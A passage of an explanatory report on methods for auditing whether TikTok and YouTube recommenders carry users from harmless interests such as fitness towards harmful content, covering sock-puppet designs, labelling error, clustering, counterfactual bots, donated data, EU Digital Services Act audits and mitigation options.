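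Another option is to watch every video after the seed for the same few seconds, whatever the video contains. The account doesn't react to harmful content, so its later behaviour can't reinforce harmful recommendations. But the seed's effect may fade. For accounts that used this method in the January test, mental health videos dropped sharply on the second day.

Some audits look for the behaviour that produces the most of a chosen kind of content. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find which interactions steer TikTok towards particular topics and sentiments. This could help a regulator find out how bad a feed can get, but we can learn little from it about what TikTok shows people who aren't trying to steer their feeds this way.

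### Labelling errors

Harmful videos are usually rare, so even low rates of labelling error matter. Suppose 1% of 10,000 recommended videos are harmful, and a labeller correctly flags 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The labeller would flag 95 harmful videos and 198 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged videos would be harmless.

| | Videos | Flagged as harmful |
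|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | 293 |

The audit would report that 2.9% of videos were harmful, almost three times the true share. About two thirds of the flagged videos would be harmless.

Comparisons between groups hold up better. If c is the share of harmful videos that the labeller catches and f is the share of harmless videos that it wrongly flags, then

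reported share = f + (c − f) × true share

When f is the same for both groups, it cancels out of the difference of differences. A true effect of 7 points would appear as (0.95 − 0.02) × 7, or 6.5 points. Jamie and colleagues rely on this argument because their labeller was only moderately accurate. But the argument doesn't apply to ratios. If the true share rose tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, the reported share would rise only 1.4-fold, from 2.1% to 2.9%.

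The argument also fails if the labeller makes more mistakes in one group's feeds. That is quite likely in the fitness audit, since fitness feeds are full of lean bodies and meal plans that software could mistake for extreme dieting. If the false-alarm rate were 6% in the fitness feeds and 2% in the cooking feeds, the audit would report a 4-point effect even if TikTok had recommended no harmful videos. Researchers can check for this by having people relabel a sample of videos from each group.

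The mental health test shows how misleading the levels can be. When a person relabelled a random sample of 100 videos, the software had found every video about mental health, but 7 in every 19 that it flagged were about something else. That means at least seven false alarms among at most 88 other videos, a rate of about 8% or more. The accounts that avoided mental health videos still had 11% to 13% of their videos flagged, which the researchers interpret as a lasting effect of the first day's search. Much of this could be false alarms. The test also had no accounts that skipped the search, so it can't show how many mental health videos TikTok would have recommended anyway. But false alarms could hardly explain the gap between 12% and 45%.

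In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), the software failed to label 96 of 5,323 items, either because the model's provider blocked them or because the model's answer was unreadable. The researchers calculated the harmful share for France with all of these items counted as harmful and again with all of them counted as harmless, which gave a range of 26.5% to 28.4%. Reporting this range is good practice because the blocked videos may well include some of the worst.

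### Thousands of posts from six accounts

The looksmaxxing test of late 2026 recorded 6,781 posts, which sounds like a large sample, but they came from only six accounts. Each recommendation depends partly on what the account did earlier, so posts on the same account tend to be alike. Statisticians describe this with a within-account correlation, ρ. It is 0 if posts on the same account are no more alike than posts on different accounts, and 1 if all the posts on an account have the same label. With N posts in total and m posts per account, the number of independent posts that would carry the same information is about

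N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is about 1,130. If ρ is 0.05, the result is 6,781 / (1 + 1,129 × 0.05), or about 118. For a measured share of 25%, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points instead of 1.

Recording more posts from each account would hardly help, because six accounts with the same correlation could never provide the equivalent of more than 6 / 0.05 = 120 independent posts. Sixty accounts with 113 posts each would produce almost as many posts as the researchers recorded, but these would be equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones.

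The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, but the test by Jamie and colleagues suggests it is about the right size. For accounts that searched about distress and then watched everything equally, the share of mental health videos had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across daily sessions. If the videos were independent, the standard deviation would have been about 6 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.04 within a session. Part of that correlation comes from the first day, when the share was higher.

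Accounts that behave identically can receive very different feeds. When Mosnar and colleagues compared the hashtags in the feeds of one such pair, the average similarity was only 10%, where 100% means identical hashtags. The audit they were repeating, from more than three years earlier, had found a similarity of 35%.

A simple way to deal with clustering is to calculate one change per account and then compare the accounts. Suppose these changes have a standard deviation of 8 points within each group. With 20 accounts in each group, an estimated effect of 7 points would have a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 12. With three in each group, the interval would be about −11 to 25, so the researchers couldn't say whether the seed had increased harmful recommendations.

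### Detection, location and contaminated seeds

Platforms try to remove automated accounts, with good reason, because people also use them to spread propaganda. TikTok banned five of the accounts Mosnar and colleagues used before their audit ended, and another 15 afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to abandon the audit there. The proxy servers they used to disguise the accounts' locations may have been the cause, because some weren't in the country the provider had advertised. However, TikTok banned none of the 68 accounts that Pecher and colleagues ran.

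A platform might also leave a suspicious account open but stop personalising its feed normally, which is harder to notice than a ban. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai, warns that platforms easily detect naive test accounts, which then produce unrepresentative data. If TikTok gave both the fitness and the cooking accounts a generic feed, the researchers would find no transfer and might wrongly conclude that ordinary users were safe.

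Under European data protection law, researchers can partly check an audit by requesting the data that a platform holds on their test accounts. When Mosnar and colleagues did this, TikTok's record of what the bots had watched was almost exactly right, but likes and follows were missing for most of the bots. A problem with TikTok's website may have caused this, since ordinary accounts were also missing this data there. Either way, an audit that used likes to seed an account's preferences might have sent the recommender no signal.

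An account's location can affect an audit's results. The 2026 study that measured harmful content in France also covered Italy and Sweden. Its labeller flagged 19.5% of the English-language videos that TikTok recommended to accounts in France, 27.5% in Sweden and 32.4% in Italy. Language alone can't explain these differences. If an audit used Italian proxies for its fitness accounts and French ones for its cooking accounts, location could produce a difference of about 13 percentage points that looked like an effect of topic.

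Keeping all the accounts in one place solves this problem but doesn't show whether the result holds elsewhere. Escher and colleagues therefore repeated their test in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan's mixed-language capital, and in a village where people rarely speak Russian, and got similar results. Truthout's *TikTok Algorithm Favored Conservative Content in 2024 POTUS Race, Study Suggests* describes Talal Rahwan and Yasir Zaki's study of political videos during the 2024 US election. The researchers, from New York University's Abu Dhabi campus, spread more than 300 TikTok accounts across New York, Texas and Georgia and followed their feeds for 27 weeks.

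A seed can also be less harmless than it looks. If researchers search for "gym tips" and watch the first 25 results, and 4% of such results promote steroids or starvation diets, there is a 64% chance that the seed contains at least one of them:

1 − 0.96²⁵ = 0.64

If a seed video is itself harmful, watching it gives the recommender direct evidence of an interest in harmful content. Researchers can avoid this by having two people check every seed video before the audit begins. A search term can cause the same problem if the platform already associates it with harmful content. Researchers can't do much about that association, so it is safer to open the chosen videos directly than to search for them.

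### Bots that copy a real person

TikTok dismissed Rahwan and Zaki's study as an "artificial experiment with fake accounts". In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) made their experiment less artificial by having bots copy the viewing of real people. They wanted to know what a person would have watched if, from some point on, that person had only followed YouTube's recommendations.

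The histories came from Nielsen's records of Americans' desktop browsing between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers chose 125 histories of 120 videos each. In 32 of these, the political content was almost entirely centrist, and the other 93 contained varying amounts of far-right content. For each history, four bots watched the first 60 videos in the same order, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. They then separated:

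| Bot | What it watched for the next 60 videos |
|---|---|
| Control | The videos that the real person went on to watch |
| Up next | The first video in YouTube's sidebar |
| Random sidebar | A random choice from the sidebar's top 30 |
| Random homepage | A random choice from the homepage's top 15 |

The researchers ran most histories more than once, because YouTube recommends different videos even to identical accounts. They gave each video the political score of its channel, with higher scores further to the right. The average was 0 and the standard deviation was 0.08, and they counted anything above 0.16 as far right. They then calculated

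preference = score of the real person's videos − score of the videos a recommendation-following bot watched

If the real person's videos averaged 0.20 and the up-next bot's averaged 0.05, the preference would be the difference, 0.15, meaning that the person chose videos further to the right than YouTube would have supplied.

The preference was positive for all three rules. In a statistical model that accounts for viewing history, the baseline gap was 0.029 for up next, 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the random homepage. These gaps are between about a fifth and three fifths of a standard deviation, and they widened as the history contained more far-right videos. For people with centrist histories, both the bots' videos and the real person's were close to neutral. The bots that followed recommendations did not become more partisan as they went on.

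A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a user starts watching different videos. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 videos of the switch, the sidebar had essentially stopped recommending far-right videos. The homepage took about as long to become neutral on average, but it was still recommending a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch.

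This design isolates the effect of following recommendations from that point on, for someone with a given history. An ordinary sock puppet can't do this, because researchers don't know what a comparable person would otherwise have watched. Viewing records can't either, because they contain only the path the person actually took.

The word "preference" slightly overstates what the subtraction measures. The real person also saw recommendations and probably clicked on some, so YouTube partly shaped the control bot's path. The recommender may also have helped create the history that all four bots started with. Because the method starts with somebody who already watches far-right videos, it can't explain how they came to watch them.

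The centrist histories are the most relevant to harmless starting points, and they provide some evidence against a general pull towards the far right. But there were only 32 of them, and the researchers compared average scores, so a feed with one neo-Nazi video among 59 neutral ones could still score close to zero. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the results apply to YouTube after it changed its recommender in 2019.

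With a small change, the same bots could test transfer. Researchers could copy the history of someone who watches fitness videos among many other things onto two sets of accounts, then replace the fitness videos with cooking videos in one set. All the accounts would then follow the same rule, so any difference in harmful recommendations between the sets would come from the fitness videos. The history would also be much more like a real teenager's than 25 clips on one subject.

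Newer bots can react to what they see instead of replaying a fixed list. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAct*, trained software agents on records of how people used short-video apps, then let the agents browse on their own. The range of content the agents received narrowed significantly. Such agents can respond to videos the original person never saw, but the result depends on whether the model correctly predicts how that person would have responded.

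### Records that people donate

Instead of imitating users, researchers can ask them for their data. In Europe and the UK, people can request their personal data from a platform and pass it on to researchers, a practice known as data donation. In February 2026, Georgia Tech announced a four-year, $1.7 million project based on the TikTok archives of more than 10,000 young people in the UK. Munmun De Choudhury leads the project, and Amy Orben of the University of Cambridge collected the archives with the young people's consent. The archives include watch histories, so the team can study people who watch a lot but never post, according to Georgia Tech's *New Study Could Show How TikTok’s Algorithm Affects Youth Mental Health*.

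With archives on this scale, researchers could find young people who had watched many fitness videos but none about extreme dieting, and count how many received an extreme-dieting video over the next month. If 80 of 1,000 did, compared with 50 of 1,000 similar people who mostly watched cooking videos, the difference would be 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 5.

That comparison would involve real feeds, but nobody would have assigned the interests at random, and some people watch fitness videos because they are already worried about their weight. Statistical adjustment can account for differences that appear in the data, such as age or earlier viewing, but an archive doesn't record how people feel about their bodies, so a survey of the same people would help.

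People who donate their data may also differ from other users. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (Yang, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users and offered them all between $5 and $16 to donate their data. Of these, 187 took part and 107, about 7% of those surveyed, provided usable data. If people with eating disorders were half as likely to donate as everyone else, the donated data would understate their number and could miss the feeds that matter most.

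TikTok's archive covers only the last 180 days, and its viewing history gives only a link and a start time for each video. Researchers have to use the next video's start time to estimate how long someone watched each one, and they have to open each link to see what the video was. The link may not work if TikTok has since removed the video, so the most harmful videos are probably the hardest to identify.

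De Choudhury's team also plans to simulate feeds, using a method similar to that of the YouTube bot study. Hosseinmardi, who led that study, is on the team. Real histories would be much better starting points for these simulations than seeds researchers invent.

### Records from a browser extension

An archive of watched videos leaves out most of what a site like YouTube offers, because people choose a few videos from long lists. A browser extension can also record those lists. The one Chen and colleagues used typically captured 20 recommendations beside each video.

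This separates the recommender's part from the person's:

harmful videos watched from recommendations = harmful videos recommended × share of them that the person clicks

Two people might each watch two harmful videos in a week. If YouTube recommended 100 harmful videos to the first person and four to the second, the first ignored 98% of them and the second clicked on half. A record of clicks alone would not show this difference.

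Chen and colleagues describe their count of people who followed recommendations into more extreme channels as a lower bound. Their browser extension worked only in Chrome and Firefox, and they couldn't tell whether a person had looked at every recommendation on the screen. Browser extensions also miss what people watch in phone apps, which account for much of the concern about teenagers.

Where a platform offers a chronological feed, a browser extension can save both the chronological and ranked feeds for the same person at the same moment. Efstratiou and colleagues call these "counterfactual feeds" and used them to study Twitter. Comparing the feeds shows how ranking changes what real users see, but not which of a user's interests caused the change.

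### What each design shows about transfer

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets with a harmless seed and matched controls | Whether the seed causes harmful recommendations | How many real users receive them |
| Bots that copy real histories and follow recommendations | What following recommendations adds to a person's own choices | How the person's history or tastes developed |
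| Donated archives | What real people watched, and in what order | Whether a harmless interest caused what came next |
| Browser extensions | What a site recommended and what people clicked | Why the site recommended it, or what happened in phone apps |

Only the first of these designs tests transfer directly, and its result may apply to very few people. Suppose the audit finds an effect of 7 percentage points for accounts that have watched only fitness videos, but 0.5 points when researchers repeat it with donated histories in which fitness makes up a tenth of the viewing. The first result would be good evidence that the recommender links the two subjects, but the second would be a better guide to what teenagers see. For somebody who watches 200 videos a day, the 0.5-point effect would mean about one extra harmful video a day.

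With 20 accounts in each group and a margin of error of 5 points, an audit that finds no effect can't rule out an effect of 4 points, which would mean eight extra harmful videos a day for someone who watches 200. The result also covers only one platform in one month. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months repeating earlier TikTok audits, partly because the published code was incomplete or missing. Some of the main findings had changed, but the original researchers hadn't released the videos their bots received, so nobody could tell whether TikTok had changed its recommender or people had started posting different videos.

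## Auditing with access to the model or its data

An auditor who has a platform's model and records can use data from real users instead of test accounts. Some of those users watched harmless videos and also engaged with harmful ones, so the auditor can check how well the model predicts their interest in the harmful videos from the harmless ones they watched.

### Hiding the harmful part of a history

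Suppose the subject is extreme dieting again. The auditor would:

1. choose 1,000 users at random from those who engaged with extreme-dieting videos, and hide all their interactions with harmful content
2. retrain the model on these users' harmless histories and everyone else's full histories
3. have the new model rank the catalogue for each of the 1,000 users, leaving out videos in their remaining history
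4. check how high the hidden videos rank.

Other people's interactions with harmful content have to stay in the training data. Without them, a model that relies on collaborative filtering would have no information about extreme-dieting videos and would fail the test for that reason alone.

A simple measure is the hidden video's percentile, which is the share of other videos that it outranks. A random order would give an average of 50%. Popular videos rank highly for almost everyone, so the auditor also needs a baseline that ranks videos purely by popularity. Heavy users come across more of everything, including harmful videos, so the auditor pairs each test user with someone who watched about as many videos over the same months, but nothing harmful. In an invented example with four pairs, the hidden videos might rank like this:

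| Pair | By popularity | By the model, for the user who watched it | By the model, for the matched user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 96% | 70% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| 3 | 40% | 72% | 45% |
| 4 | 60% | 94% | 60% |
| Average | 60% | 88% | 65% |

The model ranks the hidden videos 28 points higher than a popularity ranking does. Five of those points also appear for the matched users, so they probably reflect something active users have in common. The other 23 points come from what the model inferred from the test users' viewing, and they are the evidence of transfer. A real audit would need far more than four pairs.

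A standard way to test recommenders is to hide some of people's history and predict it from the rest. Lotan and colleagues did this with Twitter accounts. Using harmless history to predict harmful interests, however, is still only a proposal.

An audit that filters harmful videos out of users' histories could easily overstate transfer. If a user watched 30 harmful videos and the labelling software misses 5% of such videos, there is a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) that at least one stays in the supposedly harmless history. The harmful viewing may also have caused the harmless viewing, as when somebody discovers extreme dieting and then starts watching low-calorie recipes. The auditor can avoid this by using only what each person watched before their first harmful video.

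People mostly engage with what a recommender has already shown them, which also complicates the test. If the old model recommended extreme dieting videos to fitness enthusiasts, it partly determined which videos were hidden, and a retrained model may rank them highly just because it resembles the old one. Running the test separately on harmful videos that people found through search or a friend's link would help show how much this matters.

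### What a model can infer and what it recommends

A percentile of 88% sounds alarming, but in a catalogue of a million videos it leaves about 120,000 ranked higher. Someone who watches 200 videos a day might never reach the hidden one. The auditor therefore also needs the share of harmful videos in each user's top k recommendations, where k is a number such as 200. Two invented platforms show why both measures matter:

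| | Average percentile of hidden videos | Harmful share of the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform A | 95% | 0% |
| Platform B | 60% | 4% |

Suppose Platform A's model can identify people who are likely to watch extreme-dieting videos, but a filter removes those videos before they reach the feed. Platform B's model predicts interest poorly but recommends popular harmful videos to everyone. An auditor who measured only the models' accuracy would criticise A and clear B, although only B's users see the videos.

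The inference at Platform A could still cause harm if the filter missed a new kind of video, or if another team used the same profiles to choose advertisements. At Platform B, the 4% is evidence of transfer only if the matched users receive a smaller share. The auditor should also measure the top k in the finished feed as well as in the model's raw ranking, because filters and other rules act between the two.

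### Deleting one interest

The held-out test treats a person's harmless history as a whole. An auditor could find out which part matters by deleting one category at a time from the profile and recalculating the scores. In an invented example, the first number in each vector is high for content with mainstream appeal and the second for content about how bodies look. The user's profile is the average of three interests: fitness (0.4, 1.0), cooking (0.6, 0.2) and gaming (0.8, 0.0).

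| Deleted interest | Profile | Crash-diet clip (0.2, 0.9) | Comedy clip (0.8, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Fitness | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Cooking | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gaming | (0.5, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.46 |

Deleting the fitness videos cuts the crash-diet clip's score by more than half. Deleting the gaming videos raises that score well above the comedy clip's, because they had been diluting the interest in bodies.

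Deleting videos also shortens the history, which can change the scores by itself, so the auditor should compare the effect with that of deleting the same number of videos at random. Overlapping interests can hide an effect too. If someone watches both fitness and bodybuilding videos, deleting either set may change little because the other gives the model the same information.

The auditor could keep the model fixed and edit one person's profile, or delete fitness data from everyone's history and retrain. In the causal model from *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024), a user's recommendations depend on the training data from all users, and the user's ratings depend on their initial preferences, their own history and possibly other people's feedback. Editing one profile shows how the existing recommendation model uses that person's interest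 in fitness. Retraining also changes what the model has learned from everyone else, so it comes closer to showing what would happen if the platform stopped using fitness data.

Category deletion is also only a proposal for harmful content. In the closest published experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared recommenders with and without data from a source domain, but they measured fairness rather than harm.

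### Measuring distances between vectors

An auditor with the item vectors needs no user data to check how close harmless videos are to harmful ones. For example, if 3% of the 100 videos nearest to a typical fitness clip promote extreme dieting, compared with 0.5% of the whole catalogue, such videos are six times as common near the clip as they would be by chance. Ghasemian and colleagues published similarities between political videos, but using distances to measure the link from harmless to harmful categories is still a proposal.

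Distances between items are quick to calculate but can be misleading. If engineers doubled the first number in every user's profile and halved the first number in every item's vector, the inner products between users and items would stay the same, and so would the recommendations, but the distances between items would change. In the first example of user profiles, the workout tutorial at (0.9, 0.3) and the crash-diet clip at (0.2, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.51. The change would move them to (0.45, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.9) and raise their similarity to 0.64.

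Some training methods fix the scale of the vectors, which reduces this problem. Even so, distances are more useful for deciding which categories to investigate than for proving that a recommender links them. The recommender's scores and finished lists are better evidence of a link because they determine what people see.

### Films and fan fiction with content warnings

Researchers without access to a platform's model can train their own on public data. In *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) built two datasets for this purpose because they knew of none that combined people's preferences with labels for sensitive content.

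| | Films | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Ratings from 0.5 to 5 on MovieLens | Public likes, called kudos, on Archive of Our Own |
| Warnings | Votes on the website Does the Dog Die? | Tags that users of the archive add |
| Works | 32,604 | 306,111 |
| Users | 162,541 | 1,304,303 |
| Ratings or likes | 22.9 million | 45.9 million |
| Types of warning | 137 | 36 |

A film counted as having a warning if at least 75% of voters said it applied. For fan fiction, the researchers used an existing system that sorts the archive's tags into categories such as violence, suicide and self-harm.

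They then measured whether recommenders show people more of this content than their own histories contain:

Amplification@k = (share of the top k with the warning / share of the user's history with the warning) − 1

If 10% of the works in a user's history involve self-harm and six of their top 100 recommendations do, Amplification@100 is 0.06 / 0.10 − 1, or −40%. The recommender has reduced the share of such works. Zero would mean no change. For films, the history included only the quarter that the user had rated highest.

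Kovacs and colleagues generated 100 recommendations for each of 1,000 random users. In both datasets, one method picked works at random and another recommended the most popular works, meaning the films with the highest average rating or the fan fiction with the most likes. The personalised methods were two kinds of matrix factorisation, SVD and ALS. SVD predicted film ratings. ALS suits data on likes, where a missing like may mean that the reader disliked a story or never saw it.

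The personalised method amplified warnings least in both datasets. The popularity method amplified them most for films, and random selection amplified them most for fan fiction. SVD and ALS both recommended a smaller share of works with warnings than the users' histories contained.

This counts against the claim that personalisation inherently amplifies sensitive content. SVD and ALS learned only from ratings and likes, without safety rules, and both rely on overlap between audiences, which can link fitness to extreme dieting. If such methods always favoured sensitive material, they should have amplified it in at least one of these datasets.

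However, this result can't show what an accurate recommender would do, because the personalised methods predicted people's tastes poorly. In an accuracy test that hid a tenth of each user's history, only about 2 in 1,000 of SVD's top ten recommendations were hidden films that the user had rated highly. In the fan-fiction test, at 100 recommendations, ALS found about 5 hidden likes per 100,000 recommendations, almost the same as random selection and far below the popularity method's 67. Kovacs and colleagues ran that test on a tenth of the works to save computing power, so ALS might have done better on the full data.

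The film baseline ranks films by average rating, so it can put an obscure film with one perfect rating ahead of a famous one, and it was no more accurate than picking films at random. The researchers suggest that it amplified warnings because films with warnings tend to be more popular, but seven of the ten most common film warnings were associated with lower ratings. Nobody had voted on 79% of the possible pairs of film and warning. If the calculation counts those pairs as having no warning, a recommender could appear to reduce sensitive content by choosing films that few people have voted on.

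The formula also works badly for people with no self-harm stories in their reading history, who matter most for studying transfer. Their histories would cause a division by zero, so Kovacs and colleagues add one imaginary work with the self-harm warning to the history. A reader who has liked 19 harmless stories then has a history of 20, of which 5% involve self-harm. If the recommender puts four self-harm stories in that reader's top 100, amplification is 0.04 / 0.05 − 1, or −20%. This counts as a reduction, although the reader has gone from no self-harm stories to four.

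Fiction may also be a poor proxy for social media. A content warning identifies something that some people want to avoid, which is not necessarily harmful. The film warnings cover hospital scenes, shaky camerawork, farting and spitting, and a novel that deals honestly with suicide could have the same tag as one that romanticises it. About 57% of the fan-fiction works have a pornography warning, whereas most kinds of harmful content are rare on a social media platform. People usually choose a film or story deliberately, often after reading a description, and a rating or a like expresses approval. A short-video feed chooses for them and learns partly from how long they watch. Nobody in the experiment saw the recommendations, so there was also no feedback loop.

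Still, the datasets are public, so anyone could use them to run the held-out test. Researchers could take readers who liked some of the 7,628 works with a self-harm warning, hide those likes, and check whether the rest of their reading predicts them. This would test transfer to a sensitive subject and could, with little effort, reveal faults in the method before researchers try it on a platform's data.

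### Independent audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators and give researchers access to data. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that the law's strictest rules, including these, apply to services that about a tenth of the EU's population visit each month. Those services include TikTok and Meta's platforms, and the European Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026. The companies must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their services, including their algorithms. Those risks include harm to minors and to people's mental well-being.

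Audits under the Digital Services Act mostly check compliance. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that this year's risk assessments and audits measure companies against the risks listed in the Act and do not address whether the companies keep users safe. Child protection was the main subject. The auditor FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after the company again refused to verify every visitor's age. An auditor can find a missing age check without an experiment, but would need one, such as a held-out test, to measure transfer.

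Models also change during the period an audit covers. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) cites an analysis that found TikTok's auditors could not verify whether the company had modified its systems during the audit period. A test of transfer would need a record of which model version it used, since the result might not apply to the next version.

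The Commission can also investigate platforms itself. In November 2026 it announced its preliminary view that TikTok had broken the Act (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* summarises the reasoning. The Commission thinks TikTok did not adequately assess how its recommender could draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image, and that its safeguards don't work well enough. Among other changes, the Commission wants TikTok to test the algorithm regularly.

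This is the most direct official finding on the subject, but it mainly concerns a feedback loop for people who already watch videos about subjects such as weight loss. It doesn't establish that fitness videos alone lead people to such videos. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok told Reuters the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate". The finding is not final, and TikTok can respond before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide turnover.

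### Access for researchers

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways researchers can get data under Article 40 of the Act. They can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts. For internal data, they must apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then requests the data on their behalf.

Researchers have won their clearest legal victories through the public route. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that X had accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one research group access and confirmed that researchers can sue in the country where they are based. In July the Commission accepted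 X's plan to fix the problem, which includes free access to its data interface (Samuel, 2026, *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*).

Public posts and likes aren't enough to test whether preferences carry over from harmless to harmful content, because they don't show which videos a platform recommended to a particular person or which ones that person watched. Even the interfaces that platforms built for researchers have large gaps. Stravato Emes cites studies in which these interfaces left out about a quarter of the videos shown in TikTok's For You feed and half of the content in Instagram's Explore feed.

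The vetted route covers what an auditor would need. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* reports that Victor Alamercery of the European Commission told a conference in Paris on 17 November 2026 that it includes individuals' exposure to particular content and the results of tests on algorithms. Platforms must publish catalogues of their internal data so that researchers know what to ask for. Under the detailed rules on EUR-Lex, these catalogues need not be complete and do not limit what researchers can request.

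The route opened in October 2025, and progress has been slow. National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Alamercery told Brandstätter that no researcher had yet obtained access (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026).

DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened and waited about 80 working days for an answer. The application failed on five of the seven criteria, although two members of the team had taken part in an earlier pilot of the process. The regulator wanted more evidence of, among other things, the team's independence from commercial interests and its data security. Some caution is reasonable because a history of watching eating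 disorder videos could reveal an illness, but a team studying transfer would face the same demands with even more sensitive data.

A research team with access could request pseudonymised histories that record what the platform recommended, what each person watched and when, and which videos came from a search. It would also need the platform's harm labels and, ideally, its item vectors. The team could then train its own recommender and run the held-out test. That would show whether harmless viewing on the platform predicts harmful interests, but not whether the platform's own model makes the prediction. Testing the platform's model would require the company to retrain it with the harmful history hidden. Researchers can ask for the results of tests a platform has already run, but it is less clear that they could require it to run a new one.

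The platform would also supply the evidence about its own risks, and Alamercery said that researchers need to cross-check it against other sources. Test accounts are one such source. If the company's records show no link between fitness and extreme dieting, but new accounts that watch only fitness videos keep receiving diet clips, either the records are incomplete or the test accounts are unusual, and researchers could investigate which.

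## Ways to limit the transfer and what they cost

Suppose an audit finds that a platform recommends extreme dieting videos to people who watch fitness videos. Engineers could remove the dieting videos, keep them out of recommendations, limit how often they appear, change what the ranking rewards, or let users edit their own profiles. Each option interrupts a different part of the process, but most leave the model's link between fitness and extreme dieting intact.

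### Removing videos and barring categories

Deleting a video stops the platform from recommending it, but the model still associates fitness with extreme dieting. A new dieting video that looks like the deleted one, or attracts the same early viewers, can be recommended in its place. Deletion also requires a rule against the video, and borderline content often doesn't break any.

Barring a category from recommendation covers more content than removing it. The platform leaves a video up for people who search for it or follow its creator, but keeps it out of everyone's feed, or only out of teenagers' feeds. The system may still predict that a user would watch the video, but it doesn't recommend it. A mistake loses the creator some traffic instead of the whole video, so the platform can act on weaker evidence. Strict limits of this kind probably explain why TikTok showed almost no racy videos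 to Laura Edelson's teenage test accounts while Instagram showed many.

Barring harmful videos from recommendations fails when a classifier doesn't recognise a video or the platform has the viewer's age wrong. It also doesn't change the user's profile. If the platform removes crash-diet clips from the feed of someone whose profile matches those clips, the next-highest-scoring videos may be "clean eating" videos that stay just inside the rules.

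A platform could instead stop using a category of content as an input to its recommendations. For example, Instagram could ignore adults' follows of child gymnasts when it chooses videos from strangers to show them. This would interrupt the transfer, but other habits that those adults share could serve as a proxy for the missing follows. Parents who want more gymnastics videos would also get worse recommendations.

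### Limiting repetition

Limiting how often a feed returns to one subject weakens the feedback loop, because the user has fewer chances to respond to that subject. YouTube has safeguards that reduce repeated recommendations of some content, according to *Tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.

Limits on a topic's share of recommendations suit videos that do little harm individually but might do more in large numbers, such as comparisons of people's bodies. They don't prevent the first recommendation, and they can still allow many more. If at most one video in 20 may be about weight loss, someone who watches 200 videos a day can still see ten a day about it, or about 300 a month. Separate limits of one in 20 for dieting, fasting and body comparison would allow three times as many.

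The platform can apply a limit to everyone without working out who is vulnerable. It may not lose much engagement either, since Facebook's experiment with borderline nudity cut heavy viewers' exposure without reducing their engagement.

### Harm from harmless recommendations

A platform that removed every harmful video could still lead people towards harm. Jerry Chee and colleagues, at Cornell, Meta and Northeastern, model how this could happen in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*. In their model, the recommender never shows a harmful item. The user either clicks on a recommended item or instead picks something from a much larger catalogue, which represents everything available online, including harmful items.

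Here u is the user's actual taste, which the model assumes the recommender knows. An item with the vector v has an attractiveness of e^(v·u). If s is the total attractiveness of the recommended items, then

P(click) = s / (s + c)

P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × (attractiveness of harmful items / attractiveness of all items)

A larger constant c makes the user more likely to ignore the recommendations. The recommender's objective is to maximise P(click) − w·P(harm), where w is the weight on avoiding harm.

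Theorem 1 covers users whose tastes never change. For them, the fraction in the second formula is fixed, so the recommender can reduce harm only by getting more clicks. The best policy is to show whatever the user is most likely to click, regardless of w, so even a very large penalty for harm in the platform's objective would not change its recommendations.

The researchers then let each choice change the user's taste:

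new u = β·u₀ + α·v + (1 − α − β)·u

The vector v is the item the user chose, and α is how strongly it attracts them. The vector u₀ is the user's inherent taste, and β is how strongly it pulls them back. The model averages this update over all the items the user might choose. Because the new taste is a weighted average of u₀, v and the old taste, it can't grow without limit, unlike the profiles in the model by Kalimeris and colleagues.

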